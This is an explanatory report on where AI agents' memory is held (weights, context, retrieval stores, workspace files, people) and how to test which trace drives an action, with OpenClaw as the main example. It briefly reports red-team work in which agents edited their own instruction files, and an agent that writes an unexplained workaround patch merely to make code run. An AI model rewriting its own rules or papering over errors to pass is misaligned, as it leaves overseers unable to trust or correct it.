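# Distributed memory in AI agents: where it is held and how to tell which part drives behaviour

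## How a language-model agent remembers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, which engineers call the harness, that runs the model in a loop. The harness assembles the model's input, gives the model tools such as a file editor or an email account, runs those tools, feeds the results back to the model and saves the records.

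Some agents now run for weeks, and what an agent does on Thursday often depends on what happened on Monday. Information about past events may be stored partly in the network's learned weights, partly in the text of earlier conversation, partly in notes, databases, files and code repositories, and partly in the memories of the people who run the agent and expect certain things of it. Several of these places usually hold a trace of the same event, each worded differently, and the traces may disagree. Anyone who wants to explain an agent's action, or keep it from recurring, has to find out which trace it came from.

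A memory substrate is any place that keeps a trace of the past which can later affect behaviour. Some researchers use the word "memory" more narrowly. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) reserves it for a repository outside the model, while *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) counts the model's parameters as one form of memory.

### A model call starts without a past

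Each pass around the loop involves at least one call to the model. At the start of a call, the model has only its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that normally stay fixed while the agent is in use, and its context window, the text it can read in that call. The call leaves the network unchanged, which is why Luo and colleagues describe language models as stateless. A chat feels continuous because the harness resends the earlier turns with every new message. If the harness left out the third turn, the model would answer as though nobody had written it.

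Servers often keep the intermediate results of processing a long opening passage so that they need not repeat the work when the next call begins with the same passage. This saves time but adds no information about the past beyond what is in the text, since processing the same text again would yield the same results. Some research systems also carry internal vectors from one call to the next as a separate record. Hu and colleagues call this latent memory and distinguish it from "token-level" memory (text) and "parametric" memory (weights). The agents described below work with text.

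Past events that are not recorded in the weights can therefore affect an action in two ways. The harness can copy information about them into the context window, or they can take effect through the harness itself, as with a permission setting. If the operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent) prohibited a command last month, the harness will block it today whatever text the model generates, even if the context window does not mention the prohibition. Similarly, an agent may act at seven every morning because someone set a timer weeks ago that starts a model call at that time.

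### One step of the loop

Luo and colleagues put the standard picture into two lines. Without the step counter that they attach to the symbols, it reads:

m = Retrieve(M, o)

a ~ π_θ(a | I, o, m)

Suppose a user types "Put the new version of the website live". That message is the observation, o, which can be any new input, such as a user's request, a tool's output or an error report. M is the whole store of saved entries outside the model. The harness uses o to search M, and m is the few entries it returns. I stands for the standing instructions, which someone wrote in advance and which stay the same at every step. The harness joins I, o and m into one text and gives it to the model.

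The model, with weights θ, then assigns a probability to each possible continuation. This assignment is called the policy, written π_θ, and the vertical bar means "given". The sign ~ means the software draws the action a at random according to those probabilities, so two runs with identical inputs can produce different actions. Here a might be a command to run a release script. The harness runs the command, captures the output and uses it as the next o. It also writes to its records, at least by adding the exchange to a log, and the loop begins again.

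The formula has no separate place for the earlier turns of the conversation. Hu and colleagues include them by making the observation depend on the state of the environment, the part of the interaction history that the agent can see, and the task. Their version also lets each action change the environment's state. This matters because an agent that edits a file in a code repository and opens it again two hours later observes the result of its own earlier action, although that information never passed through any component called "memory".

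Hu and colleagues divide writing back to the store into formation, which turns the raw output of a step into candidate entries, and evolution, which merges those candidates into the store, settles conflicts and deletes some entries. Retrieval does not have to happen at every step. Some systems search the store only once, at the start of a task, so a note that the agent saves halfway through cannot be retrieved until the next task, however relevant it is.

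### The substrates

The weights hold what the model learned in training. Prompt history is the instructions and earlier turns that the harness puts back into the context window. A scratchpad is text that the model writes for its own use while it works, such as a chain of reasoning or a to-do list. A retrieval store is a database outside the model from which the harness copies selected entries into the context window. Files and code repositories hold the agent's products, along with instructions and notes that people or the agent have put there. The people who work with the agent also hold some of its memory.

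| Substrate | Who writes it | When it is read | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | In every call | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public; the numbers do not read as statements |
| Prompt history | The operator, users, the model and its tools | In every call for which the harness includes it | Until the session ends or a summary replaces it | The operator, through logs; users see part of it |
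| Scratchpad | The model | Later in the same task, if the harness keeps it | Usually one task | The operator, if the harness records it and the provider does not withhold it |
| Retrieval store | The model through tools, the harness, the operator | Only when a search returns the entry | Until someone or some rule deletes it | Anyone with access to the database |
| Files and repositories | The model through tools, people, other programs | When the harness loads the file or a tool opens it | Until someone changes it; version control keeps older copies | Anyone with access to the folder |
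| People | Their own experience, the agent's reports, other people | When they write, approve, correct, restart or restore something | As long as they remember and stay involved | Nobody directly, beyond what they say and write down |

The rows overlap in practice. A scratchpad that the harness saves to disk becomes a file, and a file that the harness indexes for search becomes part of a retrieval store. The copy that reached the model call is the one that matters for explaining a given action.

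The table includes people because so much of what enters the context window comes from them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. They report that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and that seemingly autonomous behaviour often depended on someone noticing a stalled job and restarting it. The software they used opens with a dialogue in which the user names the agent and sets its personality, so the user's idea of the agent is recorded before the first task. An operator's expectation of what the agent is like or will do counts as memory to the extent that it shapes what the operator writes, approves or restores. For example, an operator who remembers the agent as cautious may delete a reckless line from its persona file, so the agent stays cautious because of what the operator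 remembers.

### A retrieval worked by hand

Most retrieval stores use embeddings, because searching by exact words fails when a note and a question use different vocabulary. A separate model turns each note into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness also turns the query into a vector and looks for the notes whose vectors point in the closest directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

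Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries; two are enough to show the procedure. Let the request to put the website live have the vector (0.8, 0.6), and let the store M contain three notes:

- A, "Ask Dana before changing the production server": (1, 0)
- B, "The website goes live with the release script": (0.6, 0.8)
- C, "Dana prefers short replies": (0, 1)

All four vectors have length 1, so the division changes nothing. For A the similarity is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. For B it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For C it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60.

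If the harness fetches only the top entry, m consists of B, and note A stays in the store. The action depends on M only through m, so A has no effect on it. The model may well produce the command to run the release script without asking Dana. Someone who opened the store the next day would find the instruction to ask her and could easily conclude that the agent had ignored it, even though the model never received it. If the harness had fetched two entries, A would have been in the context window, and a failure to ask Dana would point to how the model handled the text it was given.

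Working systems add further terms to the ranking. OpenClaw's *Memory search*, part of the open-source agent's documentation, describes a typical method. The software splits notes into small chunks, scores them by embedding and by keyword in parallel, and merges the two results into one relevance score. It then multiplies that score by recency and importance factors, and finally lowers the rank of near-duplicates. Notes in dated daily files lose half their weight every 30 days, while notes in undated files keep their full weight.

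These extra terms can reverse the result above. Suppose that no keywords match and all notes are equally important, so that the relevance score is just the cosine, and that B is in a dated daily note while A is in an undated file. When B is a week old, its score is still about 0.82, which beats A's 0.80. It drops just below 0.80 by the eighth day and to 0.48 by day 30. From the eighth day on, the same request to the same model over the same unedited notes retrieves the instruction about Dana and leaves out the one about the script.

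### The layout of one agent

OpenClaw, the agent just mentioned, connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging services, tools, a scheduler and lasting memory, and people run it on their own machines. It makes a convenient specimen because most of its memory consists of plain text files in one folder, the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what the folder contains:

- AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, including rules on how to use the other files. The harness loads it at the start of every session.
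- SOUL.md holds the persona: tone, character, boundaries. The harness loads this every session as well.
- USER.md, which is optional, holds the user's stable preferences, within a budget of 4,000 characters.
- The memory folder holds daily logs, one file per date, with observations and running notes.
- MEMORY.md holds a short, curated selection of facts and decisions meant to last.

In the formula, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md belong to I, and the daily logs belong to M. MEMORY.md is partly like each, because its content accumulates from experience, as M does, but the harness loads it without a search, as it loads I. If the note about Dana had been in MEMORY.md, a session that loads the file would have included the note whatever its cosine similarity.

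The model has to retrieve the daily logs itself, using memory_search to find relevant passages and memory_get to read a particular file or range of lines. However, when a user opens a new session with a bare reset command, the harness loads the notes from that day and the day before, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template tells the model "You wake up fresh each session" and then describes the files as the agent's continuity.

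The harness may truncate even a file that it always loads. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, which describes an earlier version of the software, gives a default limit of 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 for all the loaded files together. If a file exceeds the limit, the harness shortens the copy it passes to the model and leaves the original unchanged on disk. At least 3,000 characters of a 15,000-character MEMORY.md would then be in the file but not in the model's context, like note A.

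The layout of these files doesn't reliably show who wrote them. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists the instruction files as written only by humans, and MEMORY.md as written by a scheduled background process called dreaming or at the user's direct request. Shapira and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw in early 2026 with unrestricted access to the command line, found that an agent could modify every file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. The two accounts concern different versions, and the researchers had deliberately left the agents unrestricted. Still, a convention about who writes a file doesn't stop others from changing it, as a permission would. Even when a line in AGENTS.md turns out to have caused an action, either a person or the agent may have written it.

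The developers also promise that there is "no hidden state", meaning that the model remembers only what the software has saved to disk. This is nearly right as a description of the harness, and saving memory to disk makes OpenClaw far easier to examine than an agent whose memory sits on a provider's servers. But the model's weights also hold state, and they can't be read in a text editor. Four of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with the same kinds of files around both models, so whatever the two models had learned in training lay outside the workspace.

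The harness also keeps some information outside the text files, so a person who read every file in the workspace would miss it. It stores full transcripts in a database in a separate folder, along with "standing intents", which are instructions such as "when the release comes up, mention the changelog". The harness compares each incoming message with the keywords of these intents and, on a match, adds the instruction to the context window without showing it to the user. By default, an intent can fire three times and expires after 90 days.

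### When the context window fills

A long session eventually outgrows the context window. The harness then replaces the older part of the prompt history with a summary, a step known as compaction. OpenClaw compacts when a session nears the limit, or when the model's server returns an error because the text was too long, in which case it then retries. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the recent turns stay word for word and the complete conversation remains on disk. Investigators can therefore often recover older turns that the model no longer sees in full.

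Many harnesses use compaction. Docker's software for running agents has a compaction command, and it also lets users trim single oversized tool results, such as a full build log, without changing the rest of the conversation. Trimming removes the result but keeps what the agent said about it, so the agent may go on repeating its earlier reading of a log that it can no longer check without opening the log again.

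Compacting a conversation into a summary loses detail, so OpenClaw inserts an extra turn first. The harness sends the model a private copy of the conversation with a reminder to save anything important, and the model appends what it selects to the day's log. The user sees none of this because the harness suppresses any reply that consists of an agreed code word (described in OpenClaw's notes on silent turns). The harness rejects attempts to paste whole old notes or copied paragraphs back into the log, but it does not catch paraphrases. It skips the extra turn if the session lacks permission to write to the workspace, and compaction goes ahead even if the turn fails.

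The model chooses what to save, but it can use a saved note only when the note is in its context window. Suppose a user says on Monday that nobody should release anything on a Friday, and the remark enters the transcript. When the window fills, the model may copy the remark into Monday's log, and the summary may or may not keep it. If only the log has it, the rule is on disk but missing from the next call, and the model won't see it until a search retrieves it.

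The background process can later move the rule into MEMORY.md, where every private session would load it. OpenClaw chooses which entries to promote largely by how often searches have returned them and how varied those searches were. It excludes material that came from web pages or strangers, to keep planted instructions out. A rule that matters only twice a year will probably not be promoted this way, and meanwhile its weight in the search ranking halves every month. The user can get round this by asking for the rule to go into MEMORY.md directly. The rule may end up in the transcript, the summary, the daily log and MEMORY.md, as well as in the user's own memory.

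### Different memories in different sessions

MEMORY.md often contains things the agent's owner would not want shared with others, so OpenClaw loads it only in the main, private session and not in group chats. AGENTS.md and SOUL.md load in both. The agent therefore has the same weights, instructions and persona in a team channel as in its owner's private chat, but it lacks the memories in MEMORY.md. If the rule about Fridays has been saved to that file, the agent may hold back a release when its owner asks in private on a Friday, then carry it out an hour later when a colleague asks in the channel. The difference arises because MEMORY.md is not loaded in the channel, though to the people involved it looks like inconsistency or favouritism.

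An OpenClaw agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second loop with its own context window. In the earlier version that *System prompt* describes, the only standing workspace files the sub-agent received were AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools, so it worked without the persona or the curated memory. OpenClaw now lets an agent on eligible personal set-ups draw by default on its other private conversations, but not on groups or channels.

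Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for workplace channels, attaches memory to channels rather than to individual users. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes one memory that all public channels in a workspace share and a separate store for each private channel. A user who moves from a public channel to a private one is still talking to Claude, but Claude is using a different memory store.

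Whether an agent remembers something therefore depends on the session. The documentation does not always settle which files a given session loads. *System prompt* lists MEMORY.md among the files that the harness loads on every turn and does not mention a rule about private sessions, though it allows exceptions for individual files. The harness's own record of what it loaded is better evidence for a particular session. OpenClaw's `/context list` command shows each file's size on disk next to the size of the copy that went into the context window.

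## Theories of where a system's memory is located

In the website release example, the store held the instruction to ask Dana, but the agent went ahead without asking her. Whether the agent had forgotten the instruction depends on what counts as its memory, which researchers define in at least four ways. Some place memory in the model and treat everything else as input. Some surveys of agents place it in the store outside the model. A tradition in cognitive science and philosophy assigns it to the whole arrangement of people, tools and records. Others count any lasting state, wherever it is held, that is written and later read with a systematic effect on the output.

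### Memory as part of the model

Few researchers defend the model-only view as a thesis about what memory is, and more often they adopt it to limit what they study. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys only memory that belongs to the model's architecture or to its computation while in use, and excludes systems in which outside software arranges the prompts. It covers the stored intermediate results that save a server from processing the same text twice, recurrent networks that compress a long sequence into a fixed-size state, and designs such as Titans, whose parameters change during use. It leaves out the ordinary weights that pretraining fixes, although these encode knowledge, because the survey focuses on mechanisms that change over time or actively store and retrieve information. In a typical text-based agent, very little of what the survey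 covers could hold a record of last week's events. Zhoubian and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they describe surveys that use "memory" at other levels as complementary to theirs.

A stricter version of the view follows from the formula for one step of the loop. A note can influence the model only when it is part of the input, so on this view an agent uses a file roughly as a driver uses a road sign.

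The claim that memory is in the model is correct for a single model call, but not for the agent. When the harness blocks a command that the operator prohibited last month, that earlier prohibition changes what the agent does without changing anything the model reads. A defender of the claim can reply that the harness is not part of the agent, but then "agent" just means the model, and the claim is true by definition.

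### Memory as the external store

Luo and colleagues define agent memory as an "externalized repository" that connects the fixed knowledge in the weights with a changing environment. By this definition, the instruction about Dana was in the agent's memory, but the agent failed to retrieve it. The definition is useful for repairing the system, because adding a second copy of the instruction would not help if the search ranked both copies too low.

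They also sort the contents of the repository by how far the system has processed them. "Storage" keeps trajectories, the sequences of observations and actions, more or less as they happened. "Reflection" evaluates a single trajectory and saves a critique or correction. "Experience" takes a batch of similar trajectories and extracts rules much shorter than the combined trajectories. If an agent's releases have failed three times, storage would hold three long logs, reflection might add "this release failed because the backup server was offline", and experience might produce "check the backup server before every release". The agent can then follow the rule without the logs, so someone who finds the rule may not find the events behind it.

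The boundary of the repository is less firm than the definition suggests. The simplest kind of storage in the survey is a running stream of text from which the oldest part drops out, and Luo and colleagues discuss research on longer context windows under the same heading. Training also complicates the definition. If a developer trains the rule about the backup server into the weights and deletes the note, the agent may behave exactly as before, yet the rule no longer counts as memory. This hardly matters to someone designing a database, but someone trying to explain an action would have to look in the weights as well, even though the definition excludes them from memory.

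### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner has to slow down before it lands, but wings shaped for fast flight stop producing enough lift at low speed. The crew therefore extends slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, in several stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aeroplane's weight, so the crew needs a fresh set of numbers for every landing. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), followed those numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80:

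1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aeroplane's weight on the fuel panel and opens a booklet of speed cards at the matching page. If the panel shows 121,600 pounds, that is the card for 122,000. It gives 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128.
2. This pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying repeats them.
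3. Each pilot slides four small markers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of the airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128.
4. Ten to fifteen minutes later the aeroplane begins to slow. When the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their own bugs with their colleague's and with the card.

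When it matters, the pilot only has to see that the needle is close to a marker, or bug, and know what that bug means, without recalling the number 227. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs memory aids, as pilots and psychologists commonly do, because they don't improve the pilots' own memory. They replace the task of recalling and comparing numbers with judging whether two things are close together. He attributes the memory to the cockpit because the crew creates a representation inside the system, saves it, and uses it to organise what happens later.

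His approach focuses on the physical properties of each record. A spoken number is gone as soon as the pilot has said it, while a speed bug stays in place through interruptions. The card shows the weight the crew chose as well as the speeds, and anyone can check that weight against the display a few inches above. Because the card, the two dials and possibly both pilots' memories hold the same values, the crew has several chances to notice a wrong value by comparing it with a right one.

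Some of the structure that serves as memory is accidental. The airspeed dial also has an orange marker for the target speed, with a base about ten knots wide. A pilot can tell whether the aeroplane is within five knots of its target by checking whether the needle points at any part of the marker. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the equivalent dial on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they do not state the marker's width. An inventory of intended records would omit that width.

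Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds. But he calls his account stylised, and he based the procedures on an airline's manual. He didn't remove the speed bugs from any flights to see what the crews would do, and he says that nobody can know from observation how long the pilots' own memories of the speeds last. His study shows a route by which information gets from the fuel panel to the flap handle, but it doesn't measure how much each copy along the way contributes.

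### Divided knowledge and traces in shared work

Couples and work teams often divide up what they need to remember, whereas the cockpit keeps the same numbers in several places. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory for this division. For example, one partner keeps track of the insurance and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each remembers whom to ask. The pair's memory includes what each of them knows, their knowledge of who knows what, and the conversations in which they share it.

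An entry such as "Ask Dana before changing the production server" points the agent to knowledge without containing it. If Dana leaves the company, a search may still return the note, but the agent can no longer get what she knew about the server. Inspecting the files alone would not reveal this loss.

Stigmergy, unlike transactive memory, does not require participants to know anything about each other. Biologists coined the word to describe how termites build. Each insect responds to the material that earlier insects have deposited and adds to it, which changes what the next one does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, propose that AI agents coordinate software work in the same way, through information embedded in the code repository. They point out that human developers carry much of a project's history in their heads, such as the reason for an odd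 shortcut, while an agent loses such history whenever its context window is reset.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how the traces can also do harm. One part of a program produces decimal numbers, but another part accepts only whole ones. A human developer who saw the resulting error might ask the other team what they need. An agent concerned only with getting the program to run writes a small patch that converts the numbers, and later agents find the unexplained patch and work around it. The first agent left no message and may have had no purpose beyond its own task, yet its patch constrains the others. Wang and colleagues support this example by argument, and this report later covers experiments with agents that share files and stores.

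### Otto's notebook

Hutchins and Wegner wrote about groups, while *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes a similar claim about one person's mind. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides its argument into a part about mental processing outside the brain and a more contentious part about beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument about processing with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus 200 to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference when it happens on the screen.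 They generalise this into what philosophers call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world belongs to the cognitive process if it functions as a process that we would accept as cognitive in the head.

Clark and Chalmers illustrate their account of belief with two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the written address plays the same role in what he does as her stored memory plays in what she does. They then imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside the skin but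 once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he walks there instead. Since nothing inside the two men differs, the difference in belief must be in the notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers count the address in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs, provided that his connection to the notebook is reliable, meaning that it is always at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted. They reject the alternative explanation, that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook and then reads it, because it takes "one step too many". Otto consults the notebook all day long, so the extra step would appear in every explanation of his actions without adding any information.

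That reply is weaker for agents, whose notebooks may be available in one session and not in another. When an OpenClaw agent holds back a Friday release in its owner's private session but carries it out in a group chat, the step about the notebook explains the difference. A persona file that loads in every session is closer to Otto's case than a daily log that the model has to search for, and a web page that it reads once is the furthest from it.

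### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, states the extended mind hypothesis as the claim that some of the physical mechanisms that realise cognition lie outside the skull and skin, which is stronger than the claim that outside things influence thinking. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to this stronger claim. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter of *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), and in other work, they argue that Clark and Chalmers slide from the claim that Otto's brain and his notebook interact closely and constantly to the claim that the notebook is part of his mind. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as the road isn't part of a car's suspension even though the suspension responds to every bump.

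Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning does not depend on anyone interpreting them. The marks in Otto's notebook do not meet this condition, because they mean "53rd Street" only by a convention among readers of English.

Clark replied that the notebook is part of a larger system that remembers, as a neuron is part of a brain. He never meant that coupling makes the notebook itself think, and no single neuron thinks either. He and Chalmers had already argued that a piece of information is a belief because of the role it plays, and that removing the outside component would lower a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. The argument about competence does not answer the objection, since removing something that merely supplied input would lower competence too. The argument about roles does answer it, but only for readers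 who accept that a role is enough, which Adams and Aizawa do not.

Adams later gave a chapter in *Andy Clark and His Critics* (Colombo, Irvine and Stapleton) the subtitle "Extended Information Processing Doesn't Equal Extended Mind". Explaining what an agent did requires only the information processing. An investigator needs to know whether information passed from a file through the model into an action, but doesn't need to decide whether the file was part of a mind, or whether the agent has a mind at all.

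### What an external memory adds in principle

An outside record can expand what a system can compute, whatever we call it. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the fact that a language model reads text of limited length. If the model always continues the same text in the same way, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether brackets match in texts of every length, because that requires counting without limit.

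A Turing machine can do this because it has an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell and looks up in a finite table which symbol to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can run any algorithm encoded on its tape. Schuurmans got a language model to simulate a very small one, with 15 states and two symbols.

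The construction consists of the model, a dictionary outside it and a simple program that passes text between them. The dictionary stores the symbol in each cell of the tape, the current position, a written instruction for each of the 15 states, and the next instruction. In each cycle the program takes the next instruction, fills in the symbol at the current position and sends the text to the model. The model returns a line of assignments, which the program copies into the dictionary. The cycle repeats until the next instruction is "halt".

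The model has little to do in each cycle. In state A, for example, the machine must write back the symbol it read and move right, then go to state B if the symbol was 0 or stay in A if it was 1. The instruction gives the outcome for 0 as the default, then the outcome for 1 on the condition that the symbol equals 1. When the symbol is 0, the program fills in "if 0==1", which is false, so the model has to return the default line. Fifteen states and two symbols would give 30 such prompts, but the symbol makes no difference in one state, so there are 29. Schuurmans sent all 29 to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, with random sampling turned off, and it answered every one correctly. Each cycle of any computation uses one of these prompts, so the imitation stays exact however long it runs.

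The connecting program was restricted to elementary pattern matching so that it could not supply the universality by itself. Between calls the model retains nothing about the computation, and the tape, the position and the current state are all stored in the dictionary. The weights let the model read a condition and return the right line.

Very little of Schuurmans's result carries over to a deployed agent. Its storage is finite, it usually samples its output at random, and it reads open-ended text, which nobody can check case by case. Schuurmans's dictionary finds each entry by its exact name and always returns the right one, whereas a similarity search can miss the entry that matters. Even in his setup, some models failed altogether, and he could not get reliable answers once he added an "else" to the conditionals. Above all, the theorem concerns what the system can compute when a person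 has written the right program for it. It gives no reason to expect that an agent will write the right notes for itself, or follow them.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) judged that the earlier result was weakened because the connecting program did part of the work, so they removed that program. The model they used, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads a short window at the front of a long string. Its output goes onto the end of the string and the window moves forward by one symbol, so the model eventually reads its own output. With a single prompt, they got the model to correctly apply all 2,027 rules needed to imitate the same Turing machine.

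The model is described as unaided, but something has to hold the part of the string that lies outside its context window, and that part can grow without limit. This storage could be called external memory or the model's own text. The proof is the same either way, so it cannot show where the memory is.

### Any state that is written and later read

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory without choosing a single location for it. Memory is a persistent state that training or use writes, that the system can later read, and that systematically affects the model's output. Weights meet this definition, and so do documents, databases and tool results if they enter text generation and influence it reproducibly. The paper records each item's storage location, persistence, write path and access method.

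Researchers disagree about whether the documents in a retrieval system are external memory or contextual memory. The question is easier to answer if we describe each memory by where it is, how long it lasts, who put it there and how it reaches the model, because the stored document and its copy in the context window then have separate descriptions. For example, a note about a user named Dana in a database is outside the model, lasts until someone deletes it, came from whoever wrote it, and reaches the model through a search. The copy in the context window lasts for one call or one session, was put there by the harness, and is read directly by the model. Deleting the note from the database leaves the copy in place until the call or session ends.

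The definition is unclear in places. Zhang and colleagues list contextual memory, which includes results the model computes while reading, as one of their four types, but they also say that the momentary state of the context does not automatically become long-term memory. Their definition does not specify how long a state must last to be persistent, or how large an effect must be to be systematic. It is also hard to apply to people, because an operator's belief about the agent persists and can affect what the agent does, but nobody can look up where that belief is stored or control what writes to it.

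### Form, lineage and authority

Knowing where something is stored does not say how it acts. A code repository may contain a written guideline that the model can overlook and, in the next folder, a script that makes the forbidden action impossible. *Where It Lives Is Not What It Is*, a position paper on the architecture of agent systems, proposes that developers keep a record with four fields for everything an agent system retains from experience or correction:

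- Storage substrate is the place where the item is kept, such as a file, a database or a repository.
- Representational form is prose, which a language model interprets; symbolic form, such as code, to which some program attaches fixed consequences; or learned numbers, such as weights and embeddings.
- Lineage is what the item was made from, and so what has to be corrected or rebuilt when the source changes.
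- Behavioural authority covers who or what uses the item, through which channel, and with what force. A retrieved note gives advice, a system prompt gives instructions, and a validator enforces.

The paper works through a coding agent that keeps mishandling dependencies, the outside software packages that a program needs. The agent installs versions that do not work together, or ignores the lockfile, which is the list of exact versions the project has agreed on. The people in charge want the lesson to stick, and there are several ways to keep it:

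| What keeps the lesson | Form | How it acts | How to check it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note about an earlier failure | Prose, possibly with an embedding | Advice, if a search returns it | Read it and try searches | Delete it and refresh the index |
| A written project workflow | Prose, sometimes with commands | Instruction or guidance | Have a person review it and see whether it is current | Restore an earlier version |
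| A script that detects conflicts | Executable code | Enforcement | Run tests | Revert the change or switch the script off |
| A prompt with required sections | Prose plus a structure that software checks | Instruction to the model, enforcement by the checker | Review the text and test the checker | Remove or regenerate it |
| A package for semantic search | Prose records plus embeddings and scoring | Influence over which records the model sees | Read the records and probe the ranking | Rebuild the index and verify that hosted copies are gone |

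Someone who calls all five "the agent's memory" can't tell that the first needs a reader and the third needs tests. Lineage matters when a lesson has been copied. Suppose someone corrects an error in the project workflow, but the system prompt still contains a summary of the old version. The agent keeps making the same mistake, and anyone who opens the workflow to find out why will see correct instructions.

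The paper reports no empirical validation. It proposes testing whether different reviewers would fill in the record the same way, and whether the record would reveal risks that storage labels miss. The force an item is supposed to have can also differ from the force it has in practice. The record classes a line in the system prompt as an instruction because of the channel it goes through. If the model regularly ignores that line and follows a retrieved note, the entries "instruction" and "advice" will both be misleading, and only observing the agent's behaviour could correct them. The record also lacks a field for persistence, which Zhang and colleagues include.

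### Which of these accounts a test could check

Clark and Chalmers deny that they are merely choosing terminology, arguing that treating outside processes as cognitive changes how scientists investigate them. When they discuss Otto, however, they say they do not want to debate standard usage, and that people ought to use the word "belief" so that he counts as having one. A removal test, in which an experimenter takes one memory away and holds the rest fixed, would not settle whether to follow this recommendation. Otto will miss the museum if he loses his notebook, as both Clark and Chalmers and those who regard the notebook as a source of input would expect. An agent's behaviour could not refute the definition of memory as the external repository either, because that definition only fixes the subject of a survey.

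The model-only view implies, testably, that if the weights and the context window are held fixed, changing anything else in the system's past should make no difference. For the text the model generates, this follows almost directly from how the software works, and a violation would suggest that the harness was passing on something unrecorded. The claim is false for the agent's actions, as the blocked command shows.

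Zhang and colleagues' definition can be applied to one stored item at a time. If the note about Dana never changes what the agent does across a realistic range of requests, it is not functioning as memory for those requests, even if it is stored in a folder called "memory". The result may depend on the date, because in the worked retrieval example the search returned that note only from the eighth day on. The definition does not specify how large an effect must be to count as systematic, so a tester would have to decide that first.

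Because of the redundancy that Hutchins found, the whole-system account predicts that removing one copy of a memory may not change behaviour. Suppose the rule against Friday releases is in MEMORY.md and the day's log, and Dana also remembers it and would object. Deleting the rule from either file alone may change nothing, because the other copies remain. If deleting it from both files on a Friday when Dana is away leads to a release, then each copy could have prevented the release, but an experimenter who removed them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

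## How to test which memory caused an action

Suppose a JavaScript project uses the package manager pnpm to download the outside packages it needs, and its agent always types pnpm although npm is more common. The model may have picked up the habit in training, the agent's instruction file may contain the line "use pnpm here", or the operator may open every session with a reminder to use pnpm. The agent would type the same command in each case, but deleting the file would end the habit only if the file was the cause.

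### What a log can establish

A log shows which text reached the model and what the agent did next. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) defined 120 categories for labelling the steps in such logs. They labelled 100 runs each of two software-repair agents and found that carrying out commands made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled behaviour but 17.3% of HyperAgent's. The agents had different workflows but were also working on different problems, so we can't tell from the labels which difference explains the gap.

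In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) logged 8,000 runs of a coding agent with three memory systems and had a second model judge each memory entry that reached the agent. The judge compared the entry with everything already in the context window and followed the agent's later actions. Between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries, depending on the system, had no visible influence. The agent acted on 714 entries. Of these, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and the judge could not determine the effect of the other 213.

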